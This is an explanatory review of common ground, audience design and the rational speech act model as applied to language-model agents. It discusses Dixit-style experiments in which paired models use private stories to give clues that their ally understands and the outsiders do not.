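# Common ground and privately shared knowledge among language-model agents

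## What common ground is and how agents come to share it

Common ground is the information that the parties to a conversation know or accept together, each aware that the others do too. Suppose Ruth tells Sam and Lily that a colleague's retirement party went like the Thanksgiving dinner in a certain novel. Ruth and Sam read the novel together, and Sam remembers that the host of that dinner walked out before dessert, so he knows what happened at the party. Lily hasn't read the book, so she learns only that the party resembled a dinner in it. Ruth's comparison works if she wants to keep the episode from Lily, but if she wants to tell them both, she should describe what happened.

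Psychologists, linguists and philosophers have studied such cases in people for more than half a century. Researchers have recently begun to study them in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models now also run as agents. Agents are programs that act on someone's behalf and exchange messages with other programs. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) built a game based on the example of the friend who has read the same book, using stories that only two of the four players have. Ruth and Sam's knowledge of the novel is private common ground, meaning common ground that only some of those present share. Sam, the listener who can use it, is Ruth's ally, and Lily is the outsider.

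### Knowing the same thing and knowing it together

It matters that Ruth and Sam read the novel together, or at least talked about it. Geurts (2024) illustrates why in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. Suppose Betty wants to tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow. She can email each of them separately or send one message addressed to both. Both men learn that she is coming either way, but only after the joint message can Fred ask Barney where they should take her for lunch and count on a sensible answer.

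The separate emails give each man the knowledge individually. Common knowledge, which the philosopher David Lewis analysed in his book *Convention* (1969), also requires that each knows that the other knows, that each knows this too, and so on without end. Common ground, which Robert Stalnaker brought into the theory of conversation in the 1970s, is a looser notion. It includes whatever people jointly accept as true for the sake of a conversation, even if they don't believe it, as when they adopt a working assumption or go along with a pretence.

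Let E p mean "everyone in the group believes p". Merely overlapping belief is E p, while common belief, C p, is the whole series E p, E E p, E E E p and so on. No participant can inspect that series from outside, so Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, describes an individual speaker by what she believes to be common belief. Ruth presupposes p when she believes C p. In his idealised logic, p is common belief exactly when every member of the group believes that it is. If one member lacks that belief, p is therefore not common ground, though the others may go on talking as if it were.

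Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, gives an example where the difference between common ground and privately shared knowledge determines how two people should act. Two prisoners live in separate wings. All the locks open if both press a button at noon on Sunday, but anyone who presses alone faces disaster. Each prisoner learns of this flaw from a blueprint in the library, at a different time of day. Neither should press, because neither has reason to expect the other to. Suppose someone then shows the first prisoner camera footage of the second studying the blueprint. She now knows that he knows, but he still has no idea that she does, so she should expect him not to press. A short call on a smuggled phone would solve the problem for both.

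### The regress and the shared basis

*Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) uses an example to examine how many levels of knowledge about a listener's knowledge a speaker needs. Ann and Bob read together in the early newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy tonight, but the late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Ann sees the correction and asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. If Bob has not seen the correction, he will think of the wrong film, so Ann must know that he knows about it. In a second version, Bob circles the correction and Ann later finds his circle. Bob cannot tell that she has seen it, so he will take her to mean the film in the early listing. Ann must therefore also know that Bob knows that she knows. In a third version, Ann marks the correction herself and watches, unobserved,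 as Bob finds her mark. He now knows that she knows, but he supposes that she thinks he still believes the early edition, so the reference can fail again.

Every repair admits a new counterexample. Ann would have to check an infinite list of conditions, each check would take some time, and yet people produce phrases like "the movie at the Roxy" in a second or two. Clark and Marshall called this the mutual knowledge paradox. (Their "mutual knowledge" is Lewis's endless structure. Vanderschraaf and Sillari, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001, revised 2022), use the same phrase for facts that everyone merely happens to know.)

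Ann could stop after the first few conditions, but that would still leave many propositions to check. For a group of n people, four levels contain n + n² + n³ + n⁴ propositions. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) works this out as 30 for two people, 120 for three and over 11,000 for ten. Clark and Marshall grant that people sometimes reason this way but doubt that they normally do. They write that anything beyond the fourth condition "can be obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". They also point out that children aged six to eight use definite phrases properly much of the time, yet in one study no more than half of twelve-year-olds could describe even the simpler cartoons of people thinking about each other's thoughts. They admit this evidence is weak, since explaining a thought aloud may be harder than having it.

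Their better argument concerns evidence. What would convince Ann that Bob knows that she knows? The best thing would be for the two of them to have read the correction together. But that one event settles the next condition as well, and all the conditions after it, so Ann has no reason to go through the list. Clark and Marshall took the general form of this answer from Lewis. A fact p is common knowledge in a group if there is some state of affairs, the basis, such that:

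1. everyone has reason to believe that the basis holds;
2. the basis indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that it holds;
3. the basis indicates to everyone that p.

When two people look at a candle on the table between them, each needs to assume only that the other is looking at the same time, is paying attention and is rational. An endless series follows, in which each knows that the other sees the candle, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Lewis wrote that "this is a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Both people must also rely on the same basis. In Clark's *Using Language* (1996), a father believes that he and his son both expect him home at six because of a note he left, which the son never read. The son believes the same thing because of a note of his own, which the father never got. Although their beliefs match, neither is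 justified in holding his.

Clark and Marshall describe three main bases for common ground. The first is community membership. Two people who have established that they are both psychiatrists can take knowledge of Freud for granted, provided each assumes that psychiatrists generally know about him. The second is shared surroundings, as in the candle example, which give the strongest evidence and require the fewest assumptions. The third is shared conversation, which is ordinarily weaker evidence than shared surroundings because the listener must also understand what was said. Once Ann has said that she bought a candle, she can refer to "the candle", as long as Bob heard, understood and remembers. She can also combine these bases by mentioning the candle and then referring to "the wick", because everyone knows that candles have wicks.

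Philosophers still disagree about whether the endless series describes anything real. Geurts objects that an argument may entitle people to ever higher levels of belief without their actually holding those beliefs. Lewis's version avoids this objection because it concerns reasons to believe, and people can have a reason without drawing the conclusion. Nagel reports an argument by Harvey Lederman that goes further. It holds that every step of reasoning about another person's viewpoint adds some imprecision, until at high levels nothing is left to know. Nagel herself treats common knowledge as a single state of the group, which signals such as eye contact help to produce. An experimenter can leave the dispute open because she controls the basis for common knowledge, which is what each agent receives and what it learns about the others.

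### Counterparts for language models

For language-model agents, shared training data takes the place of a shared community as a source of common ground. Two copies of one model have learnt from the same text, and different models have learnt from much of the same text. But people also organise what they know by who else knows it, and Clark argues that chatbots do not. He says they belong to no town, college or profession, and that a nuclear physicist must wonder whether to talk to one as a colleague. He offers no test of this claim. A model may well have learnt which things dentists know and lawyers do not, and whether it uses that knowledge when it writes for a dentist is an empirical question.

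The prompt (the text a model receives before it answers), or a memory that several agents can read, corresponds loosely to shared surroundings such as the candle. Ahuja and colleagues, for example, put ten stories into the prompts of two players. Two agents with the same text in their prompts are like Fred and Barney after the separate emails. Telling each agent that the other has the text moves them up one level, as the footage did for the prisoner. A file that both agents know they can both read is closer to Betty's joint message. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested image-reading models on dialogues between people with different maps and found that some models overestimate how much the two people have in common.

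For a language model, the earlier turns of a conversation seem to be the closest match to common ground, since the model can reread them. Among people, common ground also depends on how a listener was present. *Do You Know What I Know?* (2016) describes an experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) in which people described abstract figures repeatedly to one partner and then to another. They used the fewest words when the new partner had sat beside them as a silent participant, and more when the new partner had watched and heard everything on a monitor in another room. They used the most with partners who had been absent or had overheard the conversation without seeing the figures.

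Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, found that personal assistants confuse what is on record with what the user agreed to. In their test, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all sales pitches. The user accepts in one version of the history and moves on without answering in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the arrangement; otherwise it should ask. A pair counts as correct only if the assistant gets both versions right. Across four models and six memory set-ups, the best result was 23% of pairs correct. With the whole history in view, the models got between 3% and 14%. For one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, adding the text of the proposals to its stored memory raised the share of ignored proposals that it carried out from 26% to 53%. Adding a note of whether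 the user had accepted raised its share of correct pairs from 9% to 34%. All four models were small and inexpensive, so stronger ones may do better.

### Speaking for someone who knows less

Privileged information is information that one agent has and its conversation partner lacks. The University of Edinburgh's *Audience design* describes a well-known laboratory task in which a speaker sees a large triangle and a small one, while the listener sees only the large one. "The big triangle" distinguishes the two triangles the speaker sees, but "the triangle" is enough for the listener and does not reveal that there is another.

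Audience design is choosing words to fit what the listener knows. In an example from the University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground*, a speaker can call the same place "Lauder", "a town in the Borders" or "a village in Scotland", depending on who is asking. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, hold that the speaker relies on common ground to make this choice, so the listener merely knowing the name is not enough.

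Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes or wants. Audience design can use this ability but may not require it. The Edinburgh course sets out a rival account in which memory links a topic to the person with whom the speaker discussed it, so the speaker recalls the right word without reasoning about that person's mind. Wording that suits the listener is therefore only weak evidence of theory of mind.

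### Four choices in every experiment

Anyone testing these abilities in a group of agents has to decide whether to give the knowledge to a speaker and one ally, to the speaker alone, or in different pieces to everyone. The kind of difference between agents can also vary. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026) distinguishes groups whose members see the same scene but interpret it differently from groups whose members each see a different part of the evidence.

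The experimenter must also decide which agents to tell that the knowledge is shared. Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, argued that a proper test keeps the information constant and varies only whether it is common. Without that control, the results could have a simpler explanation, since a speaker who has just read a story may allude to it only because it is on her mind, without considering the listener. The experimenter therefore compares a told condition, in which agents learn that another agent has the same knowledge, with an untold condition, in which they have the same knowledge but hear nothing about who else does.

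The speaker's incentives matter just as much. Ahuja and colleagues count a message as successful when all the intended listeners understand it and nobody else does, and their games always include someone who isn't meant to understand. In one of Clark's examples, by contrast, a judge addressing lawyers and jurors together wants everyone to understand. A model that habitually spells everything out will look good at including people and bad at excluding them, regardless of how well it understands either task.

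A study can measure what the speaker says, what the listeners understand or what an agent does, and these measures can easily give different results. For example, a clue that alludes to a private story succeeds if researchers count allusions, but fails if they test understanding and the outsider guesses it anyway. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) tested what models take a sentence to presuppose. For some kinds of wording, models often scored at or below chance as speakers but close to perfect as listeners. When a model does the scoring, its own view of the situation can also distort the result. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* relays a caution from other researchers, who gave GPT-5 both participants' maps and had it annotate their dialogues. They warned that an annotator who sees both maps may underestimate how much the two people did not share.

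## What an ideal speaker would do when listeners know different things

The rational speech act model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed in 2012, quantifies audience design. In the model, a speaker chooses her words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and the listener interprets them by reasoning about why she chose them. Experimenters can use the model as a benchmark because it specifies the best clue for a given set of listeners.

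### One speaker and one listener

In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) explain the model with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only one of the words "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

The calculation starts from a literal listener, who takes words at face value and treats every object a word fits as equally likely. On hearing "blue", he gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each, and on hearing "circle", he is certain it means the blue circle. This listener is an idealization, included because the speaker would otherwise have to reason about a listener who reasons about her, and so on without end.

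The speaker rates each word by how well it would work on this literal listener. Write L(s | u) for the chance that he picks object s when he hears word u. When she means s, her chance of saying u is proportional to

exp(α × [log L(s | u) − cost(u)])

Here cost(u) is the effort of saying the word, and α measures how strongly she favors the best word. With α at 0 she talks at random, and with a very large α she always picks the best word. With α at 1 and no costs, the expression reduces to L(s | u). "Circle" always identifies the blue circle and "blue" does so half the time, so she says "circle" two times out of three. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so she uses each half the time.

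The pragmatic listener reasons backwards from this. When he hears "blue", he knows that a speaker would say it half the time for the blue square but only a third of the time for the blue circle. If he had no expectations beforehand, he now gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. Strong expectations can override this inference, which is one way for background knowledge to enter the model. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) describes how a listener whose expectations favour one object can understand a message that leaves another listener unsure.

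In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), Goodman and Frank report that these calculations closely matched participants' average bets when they divided $100 among the possible answers. People seem to manage few further rounds of such reasoning. In several experiments, participants did no better than chance when a game required further rounds, though about 15% showed some sign of deeper reasoning in a later experiment. Goodman and Frank also distinguish what listeners assume about speakers from how speakers behave, since real speakers often say more than they need to.

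The basic Rational Speech Act model leaves out private knowledge because, as Degen (2023) notes in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, it treats word meanings and prior expectations as common to speaker and listener. Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto (2023), in *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication*, prove that when knowledge is perfectly shared, the problem of two agents communicating reduces to that of one agent communicating with itself. In their theory, each agent has a set of possible plans for matching messages to meanings, and smaller sets mean that the agents assume more about each other.

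Degen describes a milder repair, in which the listener infers the meaning and the background assumptions together. If everyone knows that Alex always finishes a plate of cookies, and a friend says that Alex ate "some" of them, the listener may conclude that this was an unusual day and drop the expectation he thought he shared with the friend.

### Adding an outsider

When Ruth compares the retirement party to the dinner in the novel, her words fit one event for Sam, who has read it, and a great many for Lily, who hasn't. Ruth therefore needs a separate model of each listener. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, work out what follows for a game in which a speaker gives hints to a partner who shares her secret keywords, while an opponent without the keywords listens in. With Ruth, Sam and Lily in these roles, the value of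 a hint to Ruth is

β × log(chance that Sam understands) + ε × log(1 − chance that Lily understands)

The weights β and ε lie between 0 and 1 and express how much each outcome matters on that turn. If Lily understanding the message does no harm, ε is 0 and Ruth's problem reduces to the ordinary case of one listener.

Sam's task changes too. Suppose the keywords include "star" and "jazz", and Ruth's hint is "fusion". It fits both, because nuclear fusion powers stars and jazz fusion is a style of music, so on the meaning of the word alone Sam can only toss a coin. But imagine that Ruth earlier used "sun" as a hint for "star", and that Lily heard it. Lily would probably connect "fusion" with "sun", which gives Ruth a reason not to use "fusion" for "star". Say Lily would guess right 60% of the time if Ruth meant "star" and 10% of the time if she meant "jazz". With all weights at 1, Sam multiplies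 his 0.5 for each word by Lily's chance of failing. That gives 0.20 for "star" and 0.45 for "jazz", so he should now believe in "jazz" with a probability of about 0.69. (This follows the formula in the paper, which leaves out a scaling factor. The shortcut is exact only if Ruth's other possible hints were about equally good for both words.)

Sam has to represent what Ruth believes about what Lily believes, and Lupu and colleagues show that he has to do this whenever ε is above 0. If Ruth has forgotten that she said "sun", she has no reason to avoid "fusion" for "star", and Sam's inference will mislead him. The listener who hears "blue" also reasons about a speaker who reasons about a listener, but that second listener is only a simplified version of the first. Sam must also keep track of Lily, whose knowledge differs from his own.

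Ruth can also misjudge Lily. Even if Sam understands every hint and Ruth always picks the one she considers safest, she will fail as often as Lily actually guesses that hint. Lupu and colleagues conclude that Ruth does best only if her model of Lily is exact, but this doesn't follow from their formula. If Ruth is imperfectly rational and sometimes picks risky hints, she would do better to exaggerate the risks, because she would then choose safe hints more consistently. It matters most that she ranks the hints correctly.

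The derivation also assumes that Ruth and Sam agree on which words fit which keywords. Without having heard of nuclear fusion, Sam would not see the link to "star". Lupu and colleagues say that in their experience of the game, such gaps often cause the misunderstandings.

### One ally and two outsiders

Suppose Ruth has one ally and two outsiders, who guess independently, and she can choose one of three clues. The first is literal and describes the thing she means, the second alludes to a story that only she and her ally know, and the third is vague. In this table, the chances of being understood are invented, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

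| Clue | Ally understands | Each outsider understands | Only the ally understands | Some but not all understand | All understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Shared story | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Vague | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

For the shared story, the chance that only the ally understands is 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.48. The chance that some but not all understand is 1 minus the chance that all three do (about 0.05) minus the chance that nobody does (about 0.08).

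When only the ally should understand, the shared story is clearly the best clue. A speaker who follows the formula for Sam and Lily, extended to a second outsider and with every weight set to 1, would choose it 79% of the time, the vague clue 21% of the time, and the literal clue almost never. When everyone must understand, the order reverses and the literal clue is best by a wide margin.

The rule that some but not all must understand comes from the board game Dixit, in which players give clues to picture cards. In Ahuja and colleagues' version, the storyteller scores three points if at least one other player finds the card and at least one does not. Under this rule the vague clue succeeds 75% of the time, not much less often than the shared story, even though it uses nothing that Ruth and her ally have in common. If every listener has the same chance q of understanding a clue, it succeeds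 with probability 3q(1 − q), which peaks at 0.75 when q is one half. A language model could therefore score well by learning to give moderately obscure clues, without tracking what each listener knows.

The stricter rule is much harder to satisfy in this way. If each listener has the same chance q of understanding, the probability that only the ally understands is q(1 − q)², which never exceeds 0.15. A success rate well above that would be good evidence that the clues work differently on the ally. Experimenters who use the looser rule can get similar evidence by recording which listeners understood, or by running the same game without the shared stories.

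These figures depend on the listeners guessing independently. If all three are copies of one model and tend to guess alike, usually either all or none of them will guess correctly from a vague clue, so its score under the looser rule drops towards zero.

### Training a speaker on the difference between two listeners

In *Know your audience*, an early attempt to build such a speaker, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write image captions. They took the idea from the board game Dixit. Two listener models received each caption with four images and had to pick the one it was written for. The listeners were copies of one pretrained model, but the second saw only the top-right quarter of each image in one experiment, blurred images in another and black-and-white images in a third.

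For each caption, the speaker earned the first listener's score minus the second's, with 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. There was also a small penalty for long captions. Singh and colleagues call this method listener subtraction. It gives no credit for vagueness, because a clue that both listeners understand half the time earns 0 on average, as does a literal clue that both nearly always understand. A clue with the same chances of being understood as the shared story, 0.85 for the first listener and 0.25 for the second, would earn 0.60 on average.

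The speaker learned to describe images differently for each pair of listeners. When the second listener saw only the top-right quarter, the speaker named objects in the opposite corner. When the second listener saw blurred images, the speaker mentioned colours less and kept naming the garment, so "the yellow jacket with a black hood" became "a hooded jacket". In both cases the first listener's accuracy stayed roughly the same while the second's fell to chance. When the second listener had no colour vision, the speaker shortened the same caption to "yellow".

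In the black-and-white experiment, training widened the gap between the two listeners' accuracy on coloured pictures of clothing from 0.09 to 0.42. The most effective prompt the researchers tried, which started the caption with "the color of this image is", produced a gap of only 0.17. On ordinary photographs, training widened the gap from almost nothing to 0.16, but both listeners ended up far less accurate than at the start because colour alone is a poor guide to a photograph. The reward counted only the difference between the listeners, so it did not penalise this loss of accuracy. A speaker with the same task but only one listener never learned to rely on colour in photographs, which suggests that the reliance on colour came from the contrast between listeners.

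The experiment shows that rewards alone can teach a speaker to exploit a difference between two listeners, but not that the speaker represented what either listener knew. The speaker trained for thousands of rounds with one fixed pair of listeners, and a habit of naming colours was enough to succeed. The listeners also differed in what they could see, whereas Dixit players, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, often rely on what they have read or lived through. Current language models face a different test when they must adapt immediately after reading in a prompt that one player knows a story.

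### Dividing the effort with the listener

Working out another person's perspective takes effort, and two people who want to understand each other can share that effort. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, extend the rational speech act model to include it. They study a task in which a speaker tells a listener which object in a grid to pick or move. Curtains hide some cells from the speaker, who knows that there may be objects behind them but not what they are.

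In their model, each person gives the partner's perspective a weight between 0 and 1. A speaker at 0 describes the object as if the listener saw only what she sees, while a speaker at 1 fully allows for objects that he may see and she cannot. If the listener considers only the objects she can see, a short description is enough. If he ignores her perspective, he may choose an object hidden from her that fits her words, so she should add detail to make that mistake less likely. When perspective-taking takes no effort, both should do as much of it as possible. If the effort of going from 0 to 1 counts the same as losing 0.1 from the chance of success, the best weights in their simulation are 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener.

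Their first experiment tested whether speakers allow for what they cannot see. Across 83 pairs, speakers typed an average of 1.25 more words when curtains blocked part of their view, even though the object's shape already set it apart from everything they could see. The fitted weight was close to 1, whereas the theory predicts an intermediate weight when perspective-taking requires significant effort. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for effort to matter.

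The second experiment, with 116 pairs, repeated a well-known study from 2003 in which listeners often reached for objects that the speaker could not see. The original speakers had followed a script with deliberately ambiguous phrases, such as "the tape" when both people could see a cassette but only the listener could see a roll of sticky tape. In the new experiment, listeners made this mistake on 51% of the critical trials when speakers used the script and on 20% when speakers chose their own words. Independent judges found that the speakers' own descriptions fitted the intended object better, and the hidden one worse, than the scripted phrases did. So some of the listeners' apparent failure to consider the speaker's perspective may have come from reasonably expecting her to say enough to identify the object. Errors across both versions also fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30%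 on the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners adjusted to their partners, though practice with the display could have had the same effect.

This account fits Ruth and Sam, who want the same outcome. A brief allusion to the novel saves Ruth effort and leaves Sam to search his memory for the right episode. The account doesn't extend to Lily if Ruth wants to keep her from understanding, because Ruth cannot assume any limit on the effort Lily will put into guessing. It is also unclear what effort means for a language model. The closest equivalent may be the amount of reasoning it writes out before it answers.

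### Where real models may depart from the ideal

In the theory, a speaker chooses from a short, fixed list of utterances, but a language model must generate its own. Degen describes this as a general difficulty, since the calculations become unmanageable outside small examples and require the literal meaning of every alternative. Researchers have begun to work around this by using language models to produce both the candidate utterances and the literal listener's guesses.

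*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) did this with a game in which a speaker gives a clue to a number on a scale between two opposites. For example, "early winter" was a clue to 75 on a scale from hot to cold. As listeners, the best models of the time came close to human accuracy, and adding a rational speech act step did not significantly help them. As speakers, they improved with the step, which rates each clue by how likely the model itself would be to recover the number from it. They did better with it even than versions that reasoned step by step before answering. These models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date, but the result suggests that a model can interpret clues as an ideal speaker's listener would without using that ability when it speaks.

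*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* found that many models were more accurate as listeners than as speakers across its three tasks. Several models with downloadable weights, for instance, were better at judging whether a conclusion followed from its premises than at producing a valid one. The theory gives no reason to expect this gap, since it defines the speaker in terms of the listener. Perhaps the models can recognise a good utterance but don't produce one. If so, a model might understand an ally's allusion but, on its own turn, give a clue that everyone can guess.

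Real listeners may also be less cooperative than the theory assumes. Some speaker models plan a series of messages around what the listener already knows, and they predict the largest gain for the listener who knows most. *Must AI Spell It Out?* points out that researchers had tested these models only on simulated listeners, which fill in whatever the speaker omits and "never wonder whether the speaker has simply overlooked something". An ally who suspects an oversight may take a deliberate allusion for a mistake.

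All of these calculations start from what the speaker believes about each listener's knowledge. Hao and colleagues treat how agents form those beliefs as a separate problem that has to be solved first. A model that knows another player has read the same stories can therefore use the mathematics to work out which clue to give. The theory doesn't cover whether a model should assume that anyone else has read them when nobody has told it so.

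## Games in which two models share private stories

People can sometimes make their meaning clear to one listener while hiding it from another who hears every word. Clark and Schaefer (1987), in *Concealing one's meaning from overhearers*, studied conversation partners trying to do this. On Clark's account, a speaker gives her addressee what he needs to recognise her meaning, while an overhearer can only guess at it.

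Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark cite the study as evidence that two people settle a reference together, rather than the speaker fixing it alone. If Ruth alludes to one episode of the novel and Sam looks confused, she can try another. But overhearers also learn some of what the two establish. Schober and Clark found in 1989 that overhearers understand a conversation better if they listen from the beginning than if they join after the speakers have settled on their expressions.

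Fleming and Darley (1991) asked people to record videotapes about the locations of secret meetings and which of two objects they preferred. Some tapes were truthful, some were misleading, and some carried a hidden message for one audience behind a believable false message for another. The researchers then showed the tapes to the other people who had made tapes, their friends, their parents and adult strangers. Because all four audiences saw the same tapes, the researchers could compare how much each understood.

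Ahuja and colleagues make a similar comparison with language models and control exactly what each listener knows. Their speaker's task is harder than Ruth's in one respect, because it gives a single clue and gets no reply before the listeners interpret it.

### How Visual Allusions works

Visual Allusions is a version of Dixit played by four models, each with its own hand of picture cards. An image generator made the 156 cards, each showing four randomly chosen things, such as animals, plants, vehicles or household objects, in a dreamlike style. In each round, one player, the storyteller, chooses a card from its hand and writes a clue, which can be anything from a word to a poem. The other three players, the listeners, each add a card of their own that might pass for the storyteller's. The four cards go on the table in random order, and the listeners vote independently for the one they think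 is the storyteller's. They can't vote for their own card, so each chooses among three.

If some but not all of the other players find the storyteller's card, the storyteller and each player who found it score three points. Otherwise the storyteller gets nothing and the others get two points each. Players also earn a point for every vote their own card gets. The game ends when someone reaches 30 points.

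These rules reward the storyteller for dividing its audience, but it scores the same whether only its ally finds the card or only the outsiders do. The score therefore can't show whether the storyteller was speaking to its ally in particular.

### Clues that give the card away

The researchers first ran 100 games among seven models, without stories or memory of earlier rounds. They call a clue obvious when all three listeners find the card, obscure when none does, and just right when some do. The share of obvious clues ranged from 52% for Gemma-3-27B to 76% for GPT-5-mini, while only 1 to 8% of clues were obscure. For a card with a many-headed dragon, GPT-5 offered the pun "Too many heads of department", which lets anyone who sees the dragon find the card.

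As storytellers, the models averaged between 2.4 and 4.3 points a game, out of roughly 11 that they could have earned. A meaningless clue might have served them better. If each listener voted at random, it would succeed 67% of the time, by the earlier calculation for vague clues, whereas the models' clues were just right only 23 to 40% of the time. (Real listeners wouldn't vote quite at random, since even a meaningless clue can draw them all to the same card.)

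In pilot studies of Dixit for *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*, Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026) found that when a clue was completely ambiguous, at least one judge would often find the card by luck, and the clue counted as a success. They therefore had judges rate how specific each clue was instead of relying on the votes.

Perhaps the models gave obvious clues because they never saw the results. Ahuja and colleagues tested this with three-player games in which one model faced two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash, running 20 games for each version. Remembering the last three rounds lowered the share of obvious clues from 92% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 91% to 81% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, but only from 93% to 90% for GPT-5. All these figures are higher than in the tournament, at least partly because only two listeners have to find the card and each chooses between two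 cards.

### Ten stories in two prompts

In the main experiment, two copies of the same model received the same ten short stories in their prompts. The other two players were Gemini-2.5-Flash models without the stories. Each prompt presented the stories as the pair's favourites from a magazine they were both fans of. It suggested referring to the stories in clues so that the partner would understand and the others would not. It also suggested thinking of the stories when the partner was the storyteller, which implies that the partner would use them too. This comes close to common ground, because each player learns that the other has the stories and can tell that the other expects it to use them.

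The stronger models drew on the private stories. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of obvious clues fell by 30 to 50%. In one round, Gemini-2.5-Pro chose a card with a turkey on it and wrote that the family meeting "was even more awkward than I remembered". The clue alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, and only its partner found the card.

Even so, the three models scored only about half of what a perfect storyteller would have. They often alluded to a story but revealed the picture in the same clue. One unsuccessful clue from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "Fred says we're making good time, despite the jellyfish". Fred is presumably a character in a story, but if only one card on the table shows jellyfish, players can identify it without knowing who Fred is. An ideal speaker would check how each clue reads to someone who doesn't know the stories. These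 models seem to have stopped once they found an allusion that their partner could recognise.

### The Spark coefficient

To find out whether allies understood each other better than outsiders understood them, the researchers calculate a score they call the Spark coefficient. A storyteller's lift is the share of its clues that its ally guesses correctly, minus the average share that the outsiders guess correctly. A pair's Spark coefficient is the average of their two lifts.

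Suppose Ruth and Sam share the stories, and Lily and a fourth player, Omar, do not. Ruth is the storyteller four times. Sam finds her card three times, Lily twice and Omar once:

Ruth's lift = 0.75 − (0.50 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375

Sam is also the storyteller four times. Ruth finds his card every time, while Lily and Omar each find it three times:

Sam's lift = 1 − (0.75 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.25

Their Spark coefficient is (0.375 + 0.25) / 2, or about 0.31. It would be 1 if they always understood each other and the outsiders never understood them, and −1 if they never understood each other and the outsiders always did. Like the reward Singh and colleagues used to train their caption writer, it gives no credit for clues that are equally clear or equally vague to everyone.

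Several models had coefficients significantly above zero, though still fairly low. This shows that the allies understood each other better than the outsiders did, but the stories may not be the only reason. The allies were two copies of one model, while the outsiders were always Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the two sides were different models unless the allies were Gemini-2.5-Flash too. Two copies of GPT-5 might follow each other's associations more easily than another model could, even if neither had read a story. *Can They Dixit?* (2025), an earlier study of the game, raises the possibility that shared training helps players and suggests testing this with models from the same family.

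Some evidence suggests that models can also benefit from knowing that they are playing with a copy of themselves. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that this knowledge sometimes helped in games that reward two players for making the same choice, but not in games that require them to choose differently. The prompts in Visual Allusions don't mention that the partner is a copy, so this knowledge is unlikely to explain the result, though the two models' similar associations could still matter.

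Ahuja and colleagues report the Spark coefficient only for games with stories. If they had also calculated it for the same players without stories, they could have subtracted whatever advantage comes from being the same model. The fall in obvious clues avoids this problem because it comes from comparing games with and without stories, but the clues might only have become vaguer. Together, the two results make a reasonable case that the stronger models used the stories to communicate with their partners, but they don't show how much of the difference between listeners came from the stories.

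### When nobody says who else has the stories

In all these games, the allies learned from their prompts who shared their stories. In another experiment, the researchers tested whether models could work this out themselves. They gave the same stories to Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, which played against Gemini-2.5-Flash. In the told condition, the prompt named the other player who had the stories, and in the untold condition it did not. The models could remember the last three rounds, so they had a chance to find out.

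| Model | Condition | Storytelling score | Clues referring to a story | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Told | 4.8 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | Untold | 1.2 | 20% | 10% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Told | 5.4 | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Untold | 6.0 | 83% | 5% |

Awareness here means how often the model's written reasoning showed signs that it knew or had inferred that the other player had the same stories. A successful clue earns three points, so GPT-5 went from about 1.6 successful clues a game to 0.4, while Gemini-2.5-Pro went from 1.8 to 2. The researchers give no margins of error for these scores, so Gemini-2.5-Pro's gain of one success in five games may well be chance. Still, Gemini-2.5-Pro did no worse when it apparently had no idea that it shared the stories with anyone, and this needs explaining.

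It could do this because its clues worked as long as GPT-5 had the stories, whether or not Gemini-2.5-Pro knew that GPT-5 had them. Similarly, Sam would understand Ruth's allusion and Lily wouldn't, even if Ruth made it only because the novel was on her mind. Ahuja and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the stories influenced Gemini-2.5-Pro's clues without the model realising why this might be useful.

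GPT-5's copy of the stories may even have made no difference. A clue that alludes to a story nobody else knows is less literal, and so more likely to divide the listeners by luck. A Spark coefficient would help to show whether GPT-5 was the listener that understood, but the researchers don't report one for these games. They could also repeat the untold games with the stories in Gemini-2.5-Pro's prompt alone. If Gemini-2.5-Pro still scored about 6, its success would not depend on shared knowledge.

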